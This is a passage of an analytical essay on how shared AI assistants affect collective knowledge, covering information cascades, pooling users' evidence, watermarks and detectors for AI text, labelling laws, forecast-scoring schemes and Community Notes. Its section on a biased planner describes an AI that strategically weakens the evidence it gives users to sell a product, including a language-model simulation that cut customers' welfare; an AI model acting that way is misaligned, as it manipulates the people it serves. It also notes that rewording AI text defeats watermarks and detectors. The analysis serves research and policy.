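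At face value, these percentages mean that showing arguments produces more correct reports than showing a single suggestion whenever the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. Showing arguments also took longer, with a median time of 236 seconds when the AI was right, compared with 204 for a single suggestion. People who saw the arguments gave no better reasons in their reports than people without help. This matters for pooling because a user's own observations would reach others through those written reasons.

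In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same with a recommendation, with evidence alone, and without AI. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, so they made a different mix of mistakes, which accuracy scores can miss. Those who saw only evidence kept roughly the same standard as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 28.9 for people given a bare recommendation.

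Knowing more about the puzzles didn't protect people from this shift. If many analysts use the same tool, they may lower their standards together.

The spread of opinion can be as useful as the arguments. Suppose an assistant has independent reports from 21 doctors, each right 70% of the time, on whether a drug is safe. The majority's verdict is right 97% of the time, so a doctor who is told only the verdict will reasonably ignore contrary evidence from their own patients. But on about 6% of questions the reports split 11–10. The verdict is then right only 70% of the time, and one doctor's contrary evidence is enough to balance it. These close splits account for two-thirds of the verdict's errors. An assistant that also gave the count would let doctors use their own evidence in these cases.

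The count of reports misleads if several repeat one source, so the assistant has to know where they came from. A lopsided count will still make people act alike. Evidence helps them judge when their own signal matters, but it doesn't ensure that they reveal it.

### Asking what the user has seen

A doctor either prescribes a drug or doesn't, and in a cascade that choice reveals nothing about what the doctor privately knows. A conversation with an assistant can include the dose, the week of pregnancy and a description of the child. The obstetrician with two odd births has a reason to type these details, because they make the answer more useful to the obstetrician, whereas writing to *The Lancet* took extra work for the benefit of strangers. Conversations could therefore carry far more private knowledge than actions do, if the assistant asked the right questions and passed the answers on.

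The possible gain is large. Return to the 1,000 people who are each right 70% of the time, and suppose they decide one after another. Each tells the assistant their signal, and it gives the next person the full tally. The expected number of mistakes is then

2 × (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3)² ≈ 2.6

This is the total for the whole line, and it would hardly change with a million people.

| What people can learn from | Expected mistakes among 1,000 people |
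|---|---|
| The AI's verdict, which everyone follows | 200 |
| Earlier people's choices, with no AI | 156 |
| The majority of 43 unadvised people | 16 |
| Everyone's earlier signals | 2.6 |

Brandl and colleagues state that if all signals are public, the expected number of mistakes stays finite for any informative kind of signal. Similarly, a laboratory experiment, *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), found that larger groups learned faster than small ones when members saw one another's signals as well as their actions, but group size made no difference when they saw only actions.

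Privacy is the most obvious limit. The details that make a case worth sharing, such as a rare malformation in a small town, can also identify the patient. Randomised response, an old survey technique, protects people by adding noise. If software passes on each doctor's yes-or-no signal correctly 75% of the time and reverses it otherwise, no single report proves much about anyone. But a signal that was right 70% of the time is then right only 60% of the time, so the assistant needs about 4.6 times as many reports to reach the same confidence.

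That may be acceptable for a common question, but it would be useless for a side effect that one doctor in 1,000 has seen, because the software would produce about 250 false reports of it. People have to pass on rare knowledge with its details intact, so they must trust somebody with those details.

Consent is a separate problem, since a doctor who asks for help with a patient has not agreed to publish the case. An assistant could ask permission each time, but the people who agree may not be typical. If doctors who fear blame refuse more often, a harmful drug will look safer than it is.

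People may also answer strategically. The standard models leave this out because they assume everyone just wants to be right and so has no reason to lie. But a manufacturer's employee could pose as several satisfied doctors, and five invented reports would outweigh a lead of four among the honest ones. An investor who has found something valuable would rather keep quiet. Even otherwise honest users might exaggerate a symptom to get the answer they want. People who act against their own evidence usually risk a worse outcome for themselves, whereas typing a false report carries almost no risk. Asking people what they know can therefore reveal more than observing what they do, but it is also easier to abuse.

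### Choosing how informative advice should be

An assistant could vary how informative its advice is from person to person, whereas an economy-wide cap on AI precision would apply to everyone at all times. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a *planner*, such as an AI system, that chooses how accurate each person's private signal will be. Greater accuracy costs the planner more. People decide in turn, and each sees the earlier choices and how accurate the signals behind them were. The planner can't lie and knows no more than the public does.

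Suppose the planner wants people to be right, the public belief is that a drug has a 75% chance of being safe, and signals are normally right 70% of the time. The next doctor would prescribe the drug whatever their signal is, so a cascade has started. If the planner raises the accuracy of that doctor's signal to 75%, an unfavourable signal exactly balances the public belief. People follow their own signal in a tie, so the doctor would then not prescribe. This doctor is no more likely to be right than before, but their decision now reveals their signal, and the public belief moves either to 90% or back to 50%. The following doctor, with a normal 70% signal, is then right 82.5% of the time on average, up from 75%.

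A planner that cared only about the current user would not pay for this. Arghal and colleagues prove that the best policy for everyone has three ranges. When the public is very unsure, the planner gives a perfect signal if it can afford one. When the public is more confident, it gives a signal just accurate enough to affect the person's choice, and when the public is nearly certain, it stops spending. The policy relies on the signals having independent errors. An assistant that gives everybody the same answer can't produce new evidence this way.

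In older models, a planner can only choose what to tell people about the past. In *Crowd Learning without Herding*, the planner tells each person either to gather a signal and follow it or to take a particular action without one. At first it discloses everything, because people want to gather a signal exactly when the planner wants them to. Later their interests diverge, because someone who knew how strong the public evidence was might not gather a signal. In *Implementing the Wisdom of the Crowd*, only the planner sees all past outcomes, and it has to decide how much to reveal to people who care only about their own reward.

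Both models raise a problem for assistants, because it is hard to withhold known evidence to make people investigate and still serve the person who asked. Brandl and colleagues trace the difficulty to incentives. A planner who could dictate how strong a signal each person needs before going against the crowd could often make learning efficient, but people who are free to choose will not follow such a rule.

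*Balanced Social Learning* (Koh and Li 2025, revised October 2026) studies a case where slower learning is better. People choose between two products, each of which may be good or bad, and they differ in which one suits them. Each choice produces evidence only about the product chosen. If early reviews of one drug are excellent, everyone may take it, and nobody finds out that the other works equally well and suits some patients better.

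Koh and Li find two remedies. If all reviews are public, both products stay in use when each review changes beliefs only slightly and bad news is conclusive but rare. Confidence in two good products then rises in parallel. Sudden conclusive good news has the opposite effect, because it sends everyone to one product. The second remedy is for a designer to withhold all reviews for a long period, while people with different tastes try both products, and then publish them all. This works only if some people would initially choose each product.

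The remedy disadvantages people who choose while evidence is being withheld, because they must decide without it. That might be tolerable for restaurants, but nobody should withhold evidence that a drug causes malformations. Slower learning also brings no benefit when everyone has the same needs, because finding one good option is enough.

Antić and Pei (2026), in *Informative Imitation*, give a reason not to discourage all copying: it can make people's choices more informative. In their model, which has no planner, people decide in turn whether to adopt a new product, and each sees only how many of the last few people did. Some know for certain whether it is worthwhile, some adopt it regardless because it costs them little, and the rest need convincing. Suppose 20% know the truth, half have low costs, and each person sees the last five choices. Five adoptions in a row are 2.5 times as likely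 when the product is good as when it is bad if the people who need convincing never copy, and 7.2 times as likely if they always copy a run of five.

Copying makes runs last longer, and a longer run has passed a larger number of informed people who could have ended it. Observers can't tell how long a run has lasted, but on average it now contains more evidence. When several equilibria are possible, the one with the most copying is also best for welfare. The effect can reverse if seeing others use the product is the only way people learn that it exists. It also depends on informed people acting on what they know, so long runs would stop being evidence if an assistant persuaded those people to defer.

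### When the planner has its own aims

An assistant's developer may be paid when people buy a particular product. Arghal and colleagues also analyse a *biased planner* of this kind, whose goal is for everyone to take one action whether or not it is right. It faces the same restrictions as the benevolent planner, so it can't lie, and everyone sees how accurate it makes each signal.

Suppose the public belief is that a drug has a 60% chance of being safe, and signals are normally right 70% of the time. Without interference, doctors would follow their signals at first, and the eventual cascade would be right 78% of the time. A planner that wants doctors to prescribe the drug can reduce the accuracy of their signals to 59%. A single unfavourable signal is then too weak to outweigh the public belief, so every doctor prescribes the drug, and their choices reveal nothing about their signals. They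 are right only 60% of the time. If the drug is in fact harmful, the doctors' chance of eventually rejecting it falls from 62% to zero.

The same planner becomes more informative when opinion is firmly against the drug, because only a strong signal could then change anyone's mind. Users therefore can't recognise a biased assistant by its vagueness alone. It may give excellent evidence when opinion is against its product and little when opinion slightly favours it.

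Arghal and colleagues also simulated the problem with language models as both the planner and the customers, who decided whether to buy a car. The planner models found near-optimal strategies. When the car was bad, a planner that wanted sales reduced customers' welfare by 40–50% compared with no intervention. The customer models overreacted to signals that contradicted their beliefs. Earlier studies have found the same bias in people, but this experiment had no human customers.

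The customers knew how accurate their signals were, but this didn't protect them, because a rational person with a weak signal still does best to follow the crowd. Users of a real assistant would have even less protection, since they rarely know how much more informative its answer could have been.

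## Rules and institutions that keep sources of knowledge separate

A hospital can record what its doctors thought before they asked an assistant, but it can't tell which web pages another company's model generated, make the available models differ from one another, or pay for observations that would benefit every other hospital too. Those jobs fall to legislators, regulators, AI developers acting together, and funders of public knowledge.

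### Marking AI text

A developer that knew which documents an AI had written could leave them out of training or give them less weight. Suppose half of new web text comes from AI, and a detector catches 90% of it while wrongly flagging 1% of human text. If the developer removes everything the detector flags, about 9% of the remaining text is AI-written. If each model adds the same slant b to the text it learns from, repeated retraining leads to a total slant of 1.1b, compared with 2b without filtering. A detector that catches only 10% of AI text leaves text that is still 48% AI-written, and the slant reaches 1.9b.

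The most direct way to make AI text detectable is a watermark, a pattern that the AI's developer builds into its word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method its Claude models use. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally uses a random number to choose among them. The watermark instead computes that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check a text for it.

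In a simplified version, the model sometimes has two equally good words to choose from, and the key determines which one it uses. Claude's text then matches the key at every such choice, while other text matches half the time by luck. If a person changes a fifth of these words, half of the changed words still match by luck, so the edited text matches 90% of the time.

| Free choices in the text | Matches after editing | Chance that human text matches as well |
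|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 in 93 |
| 20 | 18 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 40 | 36 | 1 in 11 million |

A developer that applied the ten-choice standard to a million short human texts would throw away about 11,000 of them. A text's length therefore matters a great deal, and so does its subject. Anthropic notes that factual passages leave little room for the watermark, because often only one word is right. Doses, dates and counts in a case report are examples.

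A complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark, and Raschka, in *Claude text watermarking*, thinks moderate to severe rephrasing is enough. A developer also can't use the key to Claude's watermark to identify text from other companies' models, and would need a separate check for each.

Detection software needs no key because it looks for phrasing typical of AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 from recent models, and neither made a mistake. With no errors in 200 attempts, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%. The detectors agreed less on published articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human, and the labels matched on 88%. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram had labelled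 the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human.

Both detectors struggle when someone is trying to fool them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested them on text that a program had reworded to hide its origin. Rewording lowered Pangram's average score to 0.03–0.04 in the more recent of two samples. The detectors' agreement fell from 0.54 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reworded passages also used a less varied vocabulary, though this may be partly because they were longer, and longer passages repeat more words. Disguising AI text may therefore both help it get past the filter and make it worse training material.

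### What the law requires

The European Union has the most demanding rules for text. Its AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories must watermark ordinary text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Companies that don't sign have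 to show regulators that their own methods are good enough.

These rules are meant to help readers, and they may do less for developers choosing training data. Because watermark checks on ordinary text can mislead, the code lets companies restrict them to verified experts. Its examples include regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups, but not rival AI developers. A company that wanted to screen billions of pages would need either permission from every competitor or a published specification, which the code allows but doesn't require. Publishing a specification would also make the checks easier to evade, since anyone who can run them can keep rewording a text until the watermark is no longer detected.

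Publishers have a separate duty to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The European Commission exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, the review must include fact-checking, and a superficial check doesn't qualify. The exemption makes sense for pooling knowledge because a reviewer who phones the hospital to check a fact adds evidence, although one who asks a second assistant adds much less.

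China's older rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI text from many services and hidden labels in file metadata, but only encourage watermarks. Platforms must check the metadata of what users post and tell readers that an item is, may be, or is suspected to be AI-generated. A paragraph copied from a chatbot has no metadata, so the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or on detection software.

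Chinese regulators do enforce the labelling rules. Wang (2026), in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, reports that the first phase of a campaign begun in April 2026 removed more than 14,000 AI products for offences that included faulty labelling. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the regulator's statement that the main chatbots have since strengthened their labelling. But the removal figure covers many offences, and neither it nor the regulator's statement shows what share of AI text carries a label.

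California's AI transparency law requires hidden marks for images, video and audio, but not for text. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the law started to apply on 2 August 2026, with duties for large platforms to follow in January 2027. An amendment of 30 September removed the exemption for systems with a million users or fewer, but text is still not covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

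### What a label leaves out

Even a perfect watermark would show only which words an AI chose. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout. If Claude translated a Thai doctor's report of two malformed births into English, the report would look entirely AI-made. The watermark would also miss an assistant's opinion that a doctor had retyped.

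A journal or a scheme for reporting drug reactions could record where claims come from by asking authors whether each claim rests on their own observation, a named source or an AI's answer. Software can't verify the replies, but an editor could ask a random sample of authors for their case notes.

### Making models differ

Competition policy can limit one company's power to slant everybody's answers. It does less to reduce shared errors, because models from different firms make many of the same mistakes. Users who can choose between two firms' models may still get similar opinions from both if the firms train on the same web text and compete for the same benchmark scores.

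Models are more likely to err differently if they learn from different evidence. Suppose a health service averages two general models, each with an error of 5 points, whose errors correlate at 0.59 as in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests. The average has an error of 4.5 points. If the service replaces one of them with a model trained on a region's hospital records, whose errors are independent of the remaining general model's, and weights the two by precision, the result is just as accurate even when the regional model's error is 9.8 points, nearly twice the general model's.

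Hardly anyone would choose that model for personal use, since it gives worse answers on its own. That is a reason to fund it publicly, because the benefit goes to whoever combines the models. It is also a reason for procurement rules to cover where a second system's evidence comes from, as well as its test scores.

A publicly owned AI model can still learn from the same sources as commercial models. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released a public model, Apertus, in September 2025. About 40% of its training data is in languages other than English, and its makers documented the data openly, so outsiders can check what it learned from. But most of the training data comes from the public web, which commercial developers also use.

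Developers could also give models different objectives. A model trained to find the strongest evidence against the usual answer would probably be wrong more often than an ordinary assistant, but on different questions. It would suit a committee that already has the usual answer and wants to know what might overturn it.

Sometimes sharing the data is better than keeping the models different. If every developer could train on the regional records and weighted them correctly, each user would get the 4.5-point accuracy from a single model. The local systems' advantage in Acemoglu and colleagues' theorem likewise came mostly from training on people with first-hand evidence. Separate models are most useful when privacy or ownership prevents the records from being shared, or when a general model would give them too little weight relative to its other training text.

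### Paying for what the AI does not know

People have little reason to investigate if they earn as much by repeating the AI. One remedy is to publish the AI's forecast and pay people only for improving on it. A suitable payment is

score = ln(person's probability for what happened / AI's probability for what happened)

Say the AI gives an event a 60% chance and a forecaster raises this to 80%. If the event happens, the forecaster earns ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.288. If it doesn't, the forecaster loses 0.693, because ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.693. Someone who really believes 80% expects to earn

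0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.09

Anyone who copies the AI gets ln 1, which is zero, whatever happens. Exaggerating and holding back both reduce the expected payment:

| Report by someone who believes 80% | If it happens | If it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (copies the AI) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.154 | −0.288 | 0.066 |
| 80% | 0.288 | −0.693 | 0.092 |
| 90% | 0.405 | −1.386 | 0.047 |

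A person with nothing to add, who believes the AI's 60% but reports 80% to look well informed, expects to lose about 0.10. But the score on any one question depends heavily on luck. Its standard deviation in this example is 0.39, so telling a good forecaster from a lucky one with reasonable confidence would take more than 70 similar questions.

The economist Robin Hanson turned this kind of scoring into a prediction market by scoring each forecast against the one before it. The four doctors in the first section have evidence that together raises the probability that a drug is harmful from 10% to 90%. If the sponsor scored each doctor separately against the AI's 10%, all four would report 25%, and somebody would still have to combine their evidence. In Hanson's version, the first doctor moves the forecast to 25%, the second to 50%, the third to 75% and the fourth to 90%. If the drug proves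 harmful, they earn 0.92, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.18 respectively, and a fifth person who only repeats 90% earns nothing.

The payments add up to ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, because every forecast except the first and last cancels out. The sponsor owes at most ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, however many people take part. At $1,000 a point, that is $2,300.

Ordinary prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, reward the same thing. A trader profits only by knowing something the price doesn't reflect, so following an AI that other traders have already consulted brings no profit. But traders may find nobody to trade with on an obscure question. Hanson's design solves this by having a sponsor pay anyone who improves the forecast. The payment still has to cover the work. If it costs $500 to find the evidence that moves a forecast from 60% to 80%, the sponsor has to offer about $5,500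 per point of score and risk losing about $5,000.

Both methods need an outcome that someone can establish. It may take years to settle whether a drug causes malformations, and few doctors will investigate now for a payment in ten years. A sponsor could instead pay according to whether a regulator issues a warning by a certain date, but people would then be forecasting the regulator's decision rather than the drug's effects. If the judge of the outcome consults the AI, people can again profit by copying the AI.

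Economists have designed schemes called peer prediction, which pay people according to how well their reports predict other people's, without needing a known outcome to check them against. These schemes seem a poor fit for a society that shares an assistant, because when everyone can see the same AI answer, people can easily match one another by repeating it.

Somebody also has to think of the question, and before McBride's letter, few people would have sponsored a forecast about thalidomide and birth defects. Some of the money would go to people who had only run a better AI on public information, because the best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. A sponsor who wants private knowledge should therefore measure improvement over the strongest AI forecast available rather than over a popular chatbot's.

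### Who pays for public sources

AI companies have begun to pay for the text they use, but most of the money goes toward access to what people have already written. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers of its Enterprise service. The service provides fast access to well-structured copies of articles that anyone can read free. The fees help to run the site, but volunteers still write the articles unpaid. Even much larger payments wouldn't directly produce new observations, because Wikipedia forbids original research. A doctor can't add two unusual births to an article until somebody has published them elsewhere.

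Stack Overflow and the discussion site Reddit licensed their archives to Google and OpenAI in 2024. The companies that own the sites receive the fees, so the deals pay an experienced programmer nothing for writing another careful answer. The number of questions posted on Stack Overflow kept falling after the deals.

News organisations employ people to find things out, so payments to them are more likely to fund observation. In May 2025 Amazon agreed to license content from *The New York Times*, reportedly for $20–25 million a year. A flat fee like this helps to pay reporters but doesn't depend on their finding anything new. OpenAI's January 2025 agreement with Axios specifically funded local newsrooms in four American cities, including Pittsburgh and Kansas City, and so paid for reporting that might not have happened otherwise.

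Official statistics are mostly free to reuse, so AI companies have little to license. In September 2025 Google made it easier for AI systems to query Data Commons, its collection of public statistics, but someone still has to gather the figures. That same year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, short of resources, stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo, so AI assistants can't get current prices for those cities from its data.

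The terms of payment matter as much as the amount. Suppose AI companies put $1 million a year into a fund for 10,000 articles, 100 of which each report a first-hand observation that cost $500 to make. If the fund were split equally, each article would earn $100, less than the cost of an observation, so writers would do better to rewrite what others have found. If the fund paid only for new observations, each would earn $10,000. That would invite fraud, since an invented side effect looks as new as a real one, and part of the fund would have to be spent on checking.

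### Agreement across camps

Community Notes, on the social network X, is an institution that tries to measure how independent its contributors' judgments are. Users write short notes that correct or add to a post, and other users rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm fits this equation to all the ratings:

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

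Nobody declares a viewpoint. The algorithm infers it from which notes each person has liked. Support that comes from sharing a note's viewpoint goes into the last term, and the note normally needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to appear. A rough version with two camps shows the effect when 80% of raters belong to the first:

| Note | First camp finds it helpful | Second camp finds it helpful | Plain vote | Average of the camps |
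|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Note A wins a plain vote because it has more supporters, but the bridging rule ranks note B higher. The reasoning is similar to that behind the effective number of judgments. Agreement between people with different biases is better evidence than the same amount of agreement within one camp.

In July 2025 X began a trial in which AI systems write notes, while people still rate them under the same rule. This should produce more notes, and sooner. It needn't weaken the check, which depends on the raters' independence, not on who writes the notes. But if AI writes ten times as many notes for the same number of raters, each note gets a tenth of the attention. Developers may also train their systems on past ratings, which would teach the systems to write what both camps like to read, and that is usually but not always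 true.

The greater danger comes from raters who ask an assistant whether a note is right. Suppose each camp wrongly accepts a misleading note 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both accept it 4% of the time. If a shared assistant raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, both accept it 12% of the time. The algorithm would count this as the agreement between opponents that it was built to find. X could reduce the risk by asking people to rate a note before they see any AI opinion of it.

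Community Notes also does little to collect knowledge that only one person has. Raters on both sides have to be convinced, and they can't check evidence such as a doctor's unpublished cases. Community Notes works better as a filter for public claims.

### The case for leaving things alone

Many of these measures take money or effort, and some would make advice worse or delay it. Suppose an assistant raises the share of patients who get the right treatment from 70% to 80%. In a health system that treats 10,000 such patients a year, delaying the assistant by a year means 1,000 more wrong treatments. If the delay also reduces the chance of a shared mistake that would harm another 10,000 people, it has to reduce that chance by ten percentage points to offset those wrong treatments. A regulator would need good evidence to claim so large an effect.

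Nobody seems to have shown yet that a real profession or public has become less accurate because its members share an AI, although programmers ask fewer questions in public and AI text fills much of the web. Several experiments that combined people's judgments with AI's found the opposite. Better assistants may also solve part of the problem without any rule, by tracing claims to their sources or detecting that two doctors on different continents have seen the same thing.

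Rules that require labels on AI-generated text can also discourage people from reporting what they know. Uuk relays a Cambridge researcher's warning that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. A doctor who expects readers to skip a labelled case report may not bother to file it, and the profession would then lose the observation. The European Commission makes an exception for spelling and grammar correction, but a busy doctor who dictates the facts and lets an assistant write the report is doing more than that.

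The evidence is weak partly because people record so little. To find out whether a group would have judged better without its assistant, researchers need judgments from people who haven't yet consulted it, and these become harder to obtain as more people consult it first. A medical association could pay a random sample of its members to write down their opinions on a few open questions each year before they look at any AI's answer. This wouldn't worsen or delay anyone's advice, and if the unaided opinions began to prove more accurate than the profession's usual ones, the association would have a reason to consider stronger measures.
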